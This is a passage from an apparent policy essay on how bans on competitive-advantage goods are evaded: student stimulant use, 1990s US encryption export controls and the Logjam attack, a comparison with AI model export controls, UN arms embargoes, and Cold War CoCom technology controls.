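Other trials also found little benefit. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial in which Adderall had no effect on a wide range of mental tasks. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) found a few small benefits on particular tasks. But such trials may not measure what many students want from the drugs. Wessendorf notes that stimulants help more when people are tired. One Duke senior said he took Adderall the night before a paper was due and wrote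 15 pages in 11 hours.

### Whether competition drives use

If the argument about advantage is right, people should use these drugs more when they face stronger competition and when they believe their rivals use them.

The best evidence on pressure concerns schoolchildren with prescriptions. *Medical Adaptation to Academic Pressure* (King, Jennings and Fletcher, 2014) found that American adolescents were roughly 30% more likely to fill a stimulant prescription during the school year than in summer. Children from better-off families were more likely to take the drugs only in term time, especially in states with the strictest school accountability for academic results. Children with ADHD may struggle most in class, which could explain the school-year increase but not why the pattern varied with state policy.

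States also differ in many other ways, so changes in the law are more informative. Bokhari and Schneider (2009), in *School accountability laws and the consumption of psychostimulants*, compared states that introduced different accountability rules at different times and concluded that the rules affected ADHD diagnoses and treatment. *State Variation in Increased ADHD Prevalence* (2015) similarly compared how diagnosis rates changed in states with and without particular laws. According to a summary of the results in Psychiatric News (2015), penalties for failing schools were associated with more diagnoses among low-income children between 2003 and 2007, and diagnoses fell in states that barred school staff from recommending psychiatric drugs.

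These studies come close to separating cause from correlation, because children do not choose their state's laws. But they measure medical treatment, which is allowed. The laws also penalized schools for missing a standard, which a school can meet without pushing another below it, and did not rank pupils against each other. The results are therefore good evidence that pressure to perform increases stimulant use, but weak evidence that rivalry does.

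Patrick and colleagues found almost identical rates of stimulant medication misuse among college students and other young adults in 2025. This doesn't support the argument that competition for grades is the main cause, which would predict more misuse among college students. However, young people outside college may take stimulants to get through long shifts, or for fun, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of grades.

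Perceived stimulant use at Duke far exceeded reported use. Bryan described a perception that Adderall abuse was "rampant on campus", and a health official said that 30–40% of undergraduates nationally used such drugs during exam periods. In Duke's own survey, 2.4% of students had used any kind of amphetamine in the past year. A colleague of the official warned that people who abuse prescription drugs seldom answer surveys, but dishonesty would have to be extreme to explain the difference.

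Students who misuse stimulants tend to give higher estimates of how many others do. This correlation doesn't establish that the belief leads to the misuse. Users buy pills from other users and so know more users, and thinking that everybody does it may ease their conscience. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers could tell a random half of students how common misuse is and compare the two halves' later use.

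Most students who thought stimulant use was rampant did not feel compelled to join in, unlike professional cyclists when their sport's doping ban collapsed. *Non-medical Use of Prescription Stimulants Among College Students* cites a four-year study of American students in which nearly two-thirds were offered stimulants but only 31% took them. One Duke senior thought the drugs gave classmates an unfair advantage in courses graded on a curve, and responded by studying harder. He also had less to lose than a cyclist, since a student who drops a few places on a curve usually stays enrolled. Stimulant misuse among students is therefore better described as a leak than as a collapse of the ban, and misuse has declined in the United States.

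### Why almost nobody tests students

Duke does test its athletes for steroids. In *Duke University Toughens its Drug Testing Policy for Student-Athletes* (Diverse: Issues in Higher Education), the chairman of the committee that tightened this policy said that steroids "affect the integrity of the game and of the university". The committee included Sue Wasiolek, the dean who later called the rule on study drugs inconsequential.

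A sports league depends on spectators who believe the contest is fair, but a university mainly provides education, and a student who learns more with Adderall has still learned the material. An employer gains from an employee's extra work whether or not a colleague loses a promotion. Duke's dean of undergraduate education said he worried more about students' health than about cheating. The Duke medical school's recommendations on prohibited substance use (2025) cover testing and sanctions, but the reason they give is a safe and healthy environment, not fair grades.

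Universities punish plagiarism, so they do care about some unfair advantages. But a plagiarized paper is somebody else's work, whereas a student on Adderall writes her own. Students seem to see the difference too. One told Inside Higher Ed that his peers considered study drugs less serious than plagiarism.

An unenhanced student is also hard to define. The head of the faculty at the University of North Carolina objected that Adderall was "more like coffee in its effects" than like steroids. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs improve thinking no more than methods such as sleep and exercise do. Chess forbids modafinil and allows caffeine, although Wessendorf writes that high doses of caffeine can have comparably strong effects. Universities have no agreed list of banned substances to adopt, whereas the chess federation could take its list from Olympic sport.

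Medical use makes testing harder still. A urine test can't tell a patient from a roommate who took one of her pills, and *Prescription stimulants in individuals with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* notes that some students fake ADHD to get a prescription. A university would have to review the diagnosis of every student who tested positive. Testing would also miss many users, because amphetamine stays detectable in urine for only one to three days. A student who took it to study the week before an exam could pass a test on exam day.

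Even in chess, which has organizers, rankings and prizes, drug testing is sparse. Organizers put much more effort into catching players who use computers. At important tournaments they scan players with metal detectors and lock away their phones, and a player found with a forbidden device loses the game. The best chess programs are rated about 3400, compared with 2840 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, so one look at a phone can decide a game. The Latvian grandmaster Igors Rausis lost his title for using a phone in the toilet during a game.

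Players have the same competitive motive to take a pill as to hide a phone, but only the phone could make the contest meaningless. Students competing for grades also have a motive to take stimulants, but that competition doesn't give universities a comparable reason to test them.

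## Cryptography in the 1990s: controlling a good that can be copied

Unlike a stimulant pill, which is used up when somebody takes it, a computer program can be copied any number of times. In the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption software from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but they generally needed a State Department license to export strong encryption, because the government classed it as a munition, like tanks and missiles.

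US export controls on encryption were a denial control meant to protect American spying. The appeals court opinion *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999) quotes a State Department official who said that wider use of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of an expert committee's report on cryptography policy, adds that licensing let the government inspect and influence commercial products. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose much of their ability to intercept messages, but they wanted to delay that loss.

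### Forty bits

From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion. There are 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys, roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. It would need about 13 trillion trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

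The committee could find no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The government made exceptions for banking products and for software that only checked a user's identity, and it usually let American companies use stronger encryption in their foreign offices.

### From PGP to the rules of 2000

In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, written for a later court case, he explains that a Senate bill had called for manufacturers to let the government read encrypted messages. He wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal.

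PGP soon spread abroad, and the Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years. Exporting such software without a license was punishable by up to 51 months in prison, Arthur reported in The Independent. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, according to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996.

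Meanwhile, the government tried to make strong encryption compatible with wiretapping. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) describes the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two organizations would each hold half of every chip's key and release their halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. Manufacturers could choose whether to use the chip. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and the government had abandoned it by 1996.

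In May 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended that the United States leave domestic encryption unrestricted and that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". In *NRC Cryptography Report*, Gilmore (1996) sent the recommendations to a mailing list of privacy activists.

That November President Clinton moved control of most commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The White House (1996) cited encryption's growing civilian use and the importance of the market to the American economy. For two years companies could also export products with 56-bit keys, under conditions meant to encourage encryption with keys that could be recovered for the authorities.

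In September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop most of the remaining limits, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit products for review before selling them and report on exports afterwards, and the government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

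### Copying costs nothing

Cocaine smugglers have to get every kilogram they sell past customs. Even if customs officers could stop 99 of every 100 copies of a program, the remaining one could be copied for everyone abroad.

In the standard model of the drug market, the buyer of each gram pays for the risk of smuggling that gram. Suppose instead that the first person to smuggle a program demands $10,000 for the risk, and a million people then use copies. The smuggling costs each user one cent. The National Research Council's committee also pointed out that the hostile states the United States most wanted to spy on were unlikely to respect the copyright on American software.

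The government had trouble deciding what to control. In March 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a $55 book in a typeface that a scanner could read. The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book needed no license but never got an answer. In another case, officials let a cryptography book leave the country but required a license for a floppy disk with essentially the same code.

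The committee thought that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download encryption software, but that did not mean they would use it. Separate encryption programs were less convenient than encryption built into a browser or word processor, and companies wanted products from reputable sellers. PGP mainly reached people who cared a great deal about privacy. Amnesty International used it, and in 1993 a man in Latvia wrote to Zimmermann that PGP would help democrats if dictatorship returned to Russia.

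The controls also lasted almost nine years after PGP first spread abroad. Free copying explains why the government could not keep strong encryption from determined users, but not why it gave up the controls when it did.

### Suppliers in other countries

Foreign availability means that suppliers not bound by the ban offer an equivalent good. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit federal standard.

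Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, partly funded this survey. A count of products also doesn't show how many people used them or how good they were. When the National Research Council's committee examined brochures from an earlier version of the survey, it found a British product that accepted single-character keys. The surveyors had obtained fewer than a tenth of the more than 800 products on their list. Still, the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were more secure on average.

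Foreign suppliers sold specialist encryption products, but American companies had a stronger position in general-purpose software, the programs that most office workers used. A study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American codebreaking agency, found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption as of January 1996.

The controls gave foreign companies a reason to sell the strong encryption that American companies could not export. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided. By 1998 it had about half the European market for internet banking software, according to a report by government advisers that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of Brokat's revenue, because the company had used it to win customers for other products. Foreign sellers also told customers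 that every American product had a secret entrance for the US government, a claim the Clipper chip had made easier to believe.

American companies could also help foreign suppliers legally. For example, a company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese scientists developing new encryption software.

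When responsibility for encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, the law would normally have required officials to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, set that requirement aside, determining that exports could harm national security even where they were. Controls could still affect which encryption foreigners used, because those who could have bought a specialist product often used whatever came with their American software.

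### The cost to American companies

American software companies made about half their sales abroad. They could develop a weaker export version of a product fairly cheaply, but they would then have to market, support and maintain two versions, so many sold the weaker one everywhere.

Nobody knew how many sales American companies lost because of the export controls. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the National Research Council's committee could not narrow the range to within a factor of 100. Both the industry and the government had reasons to skew their estimates. A lost sale is also hard to define, since a foreign customer who expected licensing trouble might never have approached an American company.

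The delays are easier to document. One American company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had said approval would be a formality. Intruders broke into another multinational's customer support office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the usual exception for American firms did not easily apply.

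These costs created a powerful domestic lobby against the controls. The heroin ban faces no such lobby because it doesn't reduce any large legal industry's sales. The lobby against cryptography controls became stronger as internet commerce grew, which helps explain why the controls ended around 2000 rather than in 1991.

### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed a license to publish the program, plain-English instructions for writing it, or an academic paper about it. Bernstein sued, and the department later dropped its claim that the paper needed a license.

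A federal district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and again in 1997, after the Commerce Department took over the encryption export rules. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and use it to express ideas and methods. She concluded that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech because officials could refuse a license whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review their decision.

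This opinion is not a settled precedent, although people often cite it as one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* explains that the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without deciding it. That same month, another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the new rules were lawful.

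The lawsuits probably hastened the relaxation of the rules for published source code. They did much less for companies that sold finished products, because those companies needed permission to sell software, not to explain how it worked.

### Who wanted an advantage

Encryption could be copied freely, and controls on it led to court cases about speech, because it is information. That is also part of the reason it was available abroad. Zimmermann wrote PGP from published research, and he told Congress in *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (1993) that somebody else would have written such a program if he hadn't. But foreign suppliers can also undermine a denial control on physical goods. The controls cost American companies money mainly because those companies competed with foreign ones.

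Most users had no competitive motive. Encrypting medical records protects them equally well whether or not other people encrypt theirs, and encrypting email becomes more useful when others do it too. In the formula for advantage goods, *b* is close to zero for these users, and *a* rises as others adopt encryption.

Sellers did want an advantage over their competitors. Once a company has built its operations around one program, switching is expensive, so the first seller with an acceptable product can keep the customer for years. Strong encryption gave Brokat an advantage only because Netscape could not offer the same abroad.

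Governments also had a competitive motive, but the controls had little effect on the most powerful ones. The National Research Council's committee noted that major powers tended to make their own cryptography, some of it practically unbreakable.

The major powers, the buyers with the strongest competitive motive, avoided the restriction most completely. This fits the hypothesis that people have stronger reasons to evade bans on goods that give a competitive advantage, but it is weak evidence because the major powers also had the most money and mathematicians.

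### Years of delay

The committee concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered everyday software with encryption built in. Most foreign customers therefore had weak encryption if that was what American products came with.

The controls also weakened the encryption that Americans used. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but its downloadable version was limited to export strength. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship version 4 of Windows NT worldwide with 40-bit encryption, and American customers who wanted something stronger would have to replace it themselves. The FBI told the committee that export controls might have slowed the spread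 of encryption within the United States.

But most Americans did not encrypt their messages even though they were free to, so the controls can't be the only reason foreigners didn't either. The committee thought a lack of concern about security was probably part of the explanation.

The delay depended on the user. It was about zero for a major power and about four years for foreigners who used whatever encryption came with their browser. The American version of Netscape's browser had 128-bit encryption by February 1996, but companies generally could not export such products until January 2000. Intelligence agencies may have learned a great deal in that time, but the public can't tell because what they intercepted is secret.

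This delay was a partial success by the government's own standard. The controls worked best against people who did not care enough about encryption to look for it, and those people were rarely the terrorists and foreign armies that officials cited to justify the policy.

### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the harm from the export controls emerged 15 years later. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on a method of encryption. In the 1990s American websites had to accept weak methods so that foreign visitors using browsers made for export could connect. Many websites still accepted these weak methods in 2015.

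Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attack, called Logjam, works on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key over an open line:

1. An attacker who can alter traffic between the browser and the website changes the opening messages, so that the website uses export-grade Diffie–Hellman.
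2. The browser does not notice the change, and accepts a weak exchange based on a 512-bit prime number.
3. The attacker solves the exchange, obtains the secret key and reads the traffic.

The export rules limited this part of a product to 512 bits and the key that encrypted the message to 40 bits. The two lengths are not comparable, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts on the 512-bit number instead of trying every possibility.

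Much of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. The researchers spent a week on calculations for a prime of this size and could then break a connection in about a minute. They could compromise connections to 7% of the million most popular websites.

Bassill (2015), a blogger who wrote about Logjam the day after its disclosure, compares it to FREAK, a flaw disclosed that March. FREAK affected RSA, another way of exchanging keys, and also let an attacker force a connection down to export strength.

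Software makers and website operators are partly to blame for keeping these options long after anyone needed them, but they had added the options because of the controls. The risk also fell on Americans, whose communications the controls were never supposed to weaken. This risk resembles the harm from fentanyl in one respect, since counting the people who evaded the ban would not measure either.

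### PGP and AI models

In 2026, after a June export control order on models made by the AI company Anthropic, commentators returned to the story of PGP. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by ISACA, an association of information security and audit professionals, compares the official treatment of AI with that of strong cryptography in the past. The comparison seems to imply that controls on AI models will fail as the controls on encryption did.

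The comparison is weakest for models that companies offer as a service. Somebody with PGP on a floppy disk could run it on an ordinary computer forever without contacting Zimmermann. A customer of a hosted model never receives the model. He sends requests to the company's data center, which returns answers, and the company can refuse him at any time. He can lie about where he lives or buy access through a middleman, but he has to keep doing so as long as he uses the model. In this respect he is more like a cocaine user, who needs a new supply each week, than a PGP user.

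Copying becomes a problem again if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One stolen copy could supply many users, as one smuggled copy of PGP could, although running a frontier model takes far more computing power than encrypting an email. Open-weight models are closer to PGP from the start because anyone can download them.

Foreign suppliers and lost sales are problems for AI controls too, but the speech argument is harder to apply to AI. Fletcher distinguished source code, which people read, from the object code that a computer runs. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea, so they look more like object code. A company could still argue that publishing weights is speech, but it would need a broader argument than Bernstein's.

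Users' motives also differ. American users were no worse off when the man in Latvia got PGP, and anyone who wanted to write to him privately benefited. A company or an army may want a frontier model because a rival doesn't have one. We can't infer from the history of PGP how much such a buyer would pay or risk to get around a control.

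## Arms embargoes and Cold War technology controls: when states are the buyers

Governments at war have a strong competitive motive to buy weapons, because an enemy has them or may soon get them. Other states often try to cut off the supply.

### Who has to enforce an embargo

A United Nations arms embargo needs the votes of nine of the Security Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The embargo binds every UN member if the resolution "decides" that states shall stop supplying weapons, but compliance is voluntary if it only "calls upon" them to stop. The Council imposed two binding embargoes before 1990, on Rhodesia and South Africa, and 27 from 1990 to 2006. *United Nations Arms Embargoes* (Fruchart, Holtom, Wezeman and colleagues, 2007), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research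 Institute (SIPRI) and Uppsala University, examines all 27.

Each state has to police its own exporters, ports and borders. The large arms exporters and the target's neighbors matter most, according to *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny* (Vorrath 2024). Most states never report what they have done. A committee of the Security Council's members oversees each embargo, but it decides by consensus, so a single member can block it. Panels of experts investigate violations and publish the names of those responsible. Regional bodies such as the European Union also impose embargoes, which bind only their members.

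*Sanctions Sans Commitment* (Cortright, Lopez and Gerber, 2002) found that nobody had made a serious effort to enforce the embargoes on Somalia, Liberia and Rwanda. The UN Security Council set up its committee for Liberia two years after imposing the embargo. It imposed the Rwandan embargo in May 1994, after Hutu extremists had already carried out most of the genocide.

An arms embargo is meant to keep weapons from a government or rebel army. Defeat would be worse for a buyer that fears it than most penalties for smuggling.

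### What one more weapon is worth

As an invented example, suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the weapons. The table shows what ten more weapons are worth to one side.

| Own weapons | Enemy's weapons | Chance of winning | Chance with ten more weapons | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% | 80% | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 10 | 20 | 33% | 50% | 17 |
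| 10 | 100 | 9% | 17% | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 75% | 25 |

Ten more weapons help a side more against an enemy with 10 or 20 than against an enemy with 5. They help less against an enemy with 100, because the side will probably lose anyway. The last row shows an embargo that halves both arsenals. Ten smuggled weapons then add 25 percentage points to the side's chance of winning instead of 17, so the embargo makes evasion more rewarding, as a doping ban can in a contest with one big prize.

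A weapon's value also depends on the enemy's weapons. An anti-tank missile is of little use against an army without tanks. In the mid-1990s Sierra Leone was using helicopter gunships, which influenced what its neighbors tried to buy. In 2000 Charles Taylor's government in Liberia, which was under embargo, tried to get two gunships from Kyrgyzstan. According to Fruchart and colleagues, a broker used certificates that named Guinea as the recipient and sent the helicopters to Slovakia for "minor repairs". One reportedly left Slovakia in August 2000, but Slovak authorities held the other.

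### Patron states

Heroin users have to pay for their own heroin, but a foreign government may supply an army with weapons for political reasons. Bove and Böhmelt explain in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (2021) that neighboring states often want one side to win a civil war, and that sending weapons is cheaper than sending troops. A higher black-market price does little to deter a government that values the outcome of the war far more than the money.

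Permanent members of the Security Council sometimes support the targets of threatened embargoes. Fruchart and colleagues identified 21 cases in which the Council or a permanent member publicly threatened an embargo. In nine of them, at least one permanent member gave the target military support after the threat.

Patrons can also weaken an embargo when the Council writes it. The embargo on Sudan covers only the Darfur region, because the Council could not agree to extend it to the whole country. China and Russia pointed out that states could still legally supply the Sudanese government, which was supposed to ask permission before moving weapons into Darfur. According to Vorrath, the UN panel found in 2022 that violations continued unhindered and that the government had not asked for permission. A former panel member thought the sanctions mainly kept up the illusion that the UN was acting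 decisively.

After civil war broke out across Sudan in 2023, the United Arab Emirates was accused of sending weapons through Chad to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army. The UN panel on Sudan described the accusations as credible, and the Emirates denied them. In Libya, where several foreign governments armed the two sides, the UN panel on Libya concluded in 2021 that the embargo was totally ineffective.

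The embargo on the Houthi rebels in Yemen has had more effect, partly because neighboring Saudi Arabia was fighting them and wanted to enforce it. In January 2023 the U.S. Navy stopped a fishing boat carrying more than 2,000 assault rifles to Yemen. But the Houthis still get weapons, including some that the Saudi-led coalition brought into the country for its allies.

### Whether suppliers comply

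Investigators usually study broken embargoes, which can make violations look universal. Erickson (2013), in *Stopping the legal flow of weapons*, instead compared official arms exports from 22 leading suppliers to 189 countries, with and without embargoes, from 1981 to 2004. She allowed for differences in wealth, democracy, alliances and oil production. An embargo reduced the chance that a supplier would send small arms to a given country in a given year by 6.4 percentage points, and it also reduced exports of heavy weapons.

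The results were similar when Erickson looked only at countries likely to face an embargo, such as those at war or with poor human rights records. So the poverty or instability of many embargoed countries probably doesn't fully explain why suppliers sold them less. But her data leave out smuggling, and full embargoes had a clear effect on small arms only from the mid-1990s.

A 2010 study by the political scientist Moore found no official deliveries of heavy weapons to six countries under UN embargo, including Iraq, Liberia and Rwanda. But Moore found that some states break embargoes openly to show support for one side. During the embargo on Yugoslavia, for example, Russia and the United Kingdom supplied missiles and engines for combat aircraft to the embargoed forces.

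Suppliers can also send weapons to a neighbor of the embargoed country. Bove and Böhmelt compared the neighbors of states at war that were under embargo with the neighbors of those that were not. Between 1960 and 2018, an embargo raised the neighbors' imports of heavy weapons by more than 70%. Exporters that sold less to the embargoed country sold more to its neighbors.

This suggests smuggling, but nobody observed the weapons crossing the border. Neighbors may instead have armed themselves out of fear, although they were no more likely to get into a war with another state after the embargo. The 70% figure is also sensitive to countries that went from importing nothing to importing something, because on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, such a change counts as an enormous increase.

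### What share prices reveal

*Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) used the share prices of 153 arms makers to look for illegal sales. When fighting suddenly gets worse in a country under embargo, a company that obeys the embargo gains nothing from the extra demand and must wait longer for legal sales to resume, so its shares should fall if they move at all. A company that sells illegally gains customers, so its shares should rise if investors know or suspect what it is doing.

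The economists examined 18 unexpected events during embargoes on eight countries, including Angola, Sudan and Yugoslavia. They measured how much each company's share price moved over three days beyond what they would normally expect. Events that worsened a conflict lowered the share prices of companies based in countries with little corruption by 0.4%, and raised those of companies in highly corrupt countries by more than 1%. The pattern appeared in at least 13 of the 18 events. It did not appear when fighting changed in the same countries outside an embargo, so differences in what the companies made are a less likely explanation.

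From these movements, DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimated that illegal sales earned a typical violator $1 million to $3 million a year. The profit estimate depends on their model of the arms market, and the method assumes that investors are well informed. The results also don't show whether a company smuggled weapons itself or sold to a middleman who did. The fall in the other companies' shares is evidence that embargoes stop some sales, since a longer embargo wouldn't hurt a company that ignored it.

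### Which goals embargoes meet

Brzoska (2009), in *A quantitative analysis of arms embargoes*, separately measures whether an embargo changes the target's policy, whether it changes the flow of arms, and whether the states that imposed it are satisfied. His results, as Erickson cites them, suggest that embargoes by the UN, the European Union and the United States cut the target's arms imports by 39%, a substantial reduction that still leaves most of the trade in place.

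Embargoes seem to limit heavy weapons better than small arms. Most recorded violations in West Africa involved small arms and ammunition, often from European stockpiles left over from the Cold War. Rifles are easy to hide and need little maintenance, whereas helicopters need spare parts and trained crews. Limiting heavy weapons is an achievement, but militias can still kill a great many civilians with rifles. Embargoes also fail to keep heavy weapons out when a powerful state sends them, as several did in Libya.

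Fruchart and colleagues concluded that the West African embargoes did not make weapons expensive enough to force the fighters to make a lasting peace. However, shortages sometimes affected the fighting. During Liberia's first civil war, peace talks coincided with ammunition shortages, and fighting resumed when new supplies arrived. In August 2003, Nigerian peacekeepers seized a shipment reportedly meant for Taylor's forces. He left office that month, under attack from rebels who were still getting supplies.

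Another approach is to cut the target's income. After the Security Council banned diamond exports by the Angolan rebel movement UNITA in 1998, its revenue and fighting ability fell sharply. Armies that sell diamonds or timber to buy weapons are vulnerable to this, unlike armies with a rich patron.

Embargoes have a weaker record of changing what the target does. Among the 27 embargoes, Fruchart and colleagues found that behavior improved in about a quarter of the yearly observations. The share was higher where fewer borders were open to the target, and UN peacekeepers also seemed to help. Only two of the 21 threatened embargoes were followed by improved behavior without the Council imposing them. These are correlations, and a war may become less violent because one side is winning rather than because of an embargo.

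Announcing an embargo also signals disapproval, even if the embargo stops no weapons. But Vorrath warns that the signal weakens when states repeatedly break the embargo without consequences.

### Bosnia and the frozen imbalance

An embargo on both sides of a war favors the side that already has more weapons. The UN imposed one on all of Yugoslavia in September 1991, as the country was breaking up. Serb forces were already well armed from domestic sources and reportedly supported the embargo. Bosnia, Croatia and Slovenia had to buy on the black market. The embargo still applied to Bosnia after it became independent and joined the UN.

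The Bosnian government argued that the embargo denied it the means to defend itself. The United States Congress voted in 1995 to stop observing it, but President Clinton vetoed the bill. Britain and France, which had peacekeepers in Bosnia, feared that more weapons would mean more fighting and that the Serbs would get more weapons too.

Both arguments can be right. In the invented example, a side with ten weapons against 30 has a 25% chance of winning. If lifting the embargo lets each side buy 20 more, the weaker side's chance rises to 37.5%, but the total number of weapons doubles from 40 to 80. Whether to lift the embargo depends on whether a more equal war would end sooner or only kill more people.

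Evasion eventually reduced the imbalance. In 1994 the Clinton administration decided not to object when Croatia proposed to let Iranian weapons through to Bosnia. Croatian and Bosnian forces made large gains in 1995, and the war ended that year. NATO was also bombing the Bosnian Serbs, so we can't tell how much the smuggled weapons contributed, but if they helped to end the war, evading the embargo did some good.

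### CoCom

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of products with military uses, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. There was no treaty, and each government enforced the lists on its own companies.

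*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) studies CoCom for lessons about today's technology controls on China. It finds that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the lists of controlled goods were short, but became porous in the 1970s and 1980s. By the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had about 1,000 agents around the world stealing technology by bribing customs officials, setting up dummy companies and getting jobs in Western firms. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services.

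Some Western companies knowingly sold forbidden goods. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied advanced milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The submarines became much harder for NATO to track. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. One of the French government's excuses was that CoCom "did not work very well".

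This is how a collapse starts among suppliers, because each has less reason to give up sales once others are making them. Members could also request exceptions, and as the United States asked for more in the 1970s, its allies did too, until there were thousands a year. But CoCom never collapsed completely, and it outlasted the Soviet Union.

The lists also tended to grow. American officials came to see almost any advanced technology as a source of military power, and presidents used export controls to punish the Soviet Union for unrelated actions. Members of Congress publicized any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet army, such as the sale of Western equipment to a factory whose trucks carried troops into Afghanistan. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in shops.

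When the lists of controlled goods were longer, the allies lost more trade and had more reason to break the controls. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the American rules and fulfill their contracts.

### Whether CoCom worked

In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Galeev and Sastry judge the export control regime more favorably, writing that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". But they also call enforcement its "Achilles heel" and later allow that its results may have been mixed.

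The two accounts agree on most of the facts but emphasize different measures of success. Lind and Mastanduno ask whether the Soviet Union got the technology, whether it remained a dangerous military rival, and how much the controls hurt the alliance. CoCom did badly by those standards. Galeev and Sastry don't define success, but they stress that the Soviet Union never developed a computer industry that could compete abroad, and that CoCom reinforced America's early lead. The West clearly succeeded in that sense, though not necessarily because of CoCom.

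The best evidence for CoCom suggests that it may have delayed Soviet technological progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He had an interest in thinking so, but the economist Philip Hanson also concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. But the Defense Department calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

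The Soviet economy was also bad at using the technology it got. Factory managers risked missing their production quotas if they experimented with new equipment. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and making three turns counterclockwise. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee pursuing the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another.

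Lind and Mastanduno therefore think that central planning held the Soviet Union back more than CoCom did. This is plausible, but the two causes are hard to separate. A factory with a smuggled machine often has to manage without the spare parts, training and repairs that legal buyers can usually get from the manufacturer, so export controls can worsen the effects of poor management even when the machine gets through. This did not happen in the Toshiba case, because the suppliers kept updating the software on Soviet premises until 1984.

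### High-performance computers in the 1990s

After the Cold War, the United States continued to restrict exports of powerful computers, setting the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In an opinion article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis argues that this policy failed because buyers could combine several chips that were each below the limit, and because ordinary chips improved so fast that officials constantly had to raise it.

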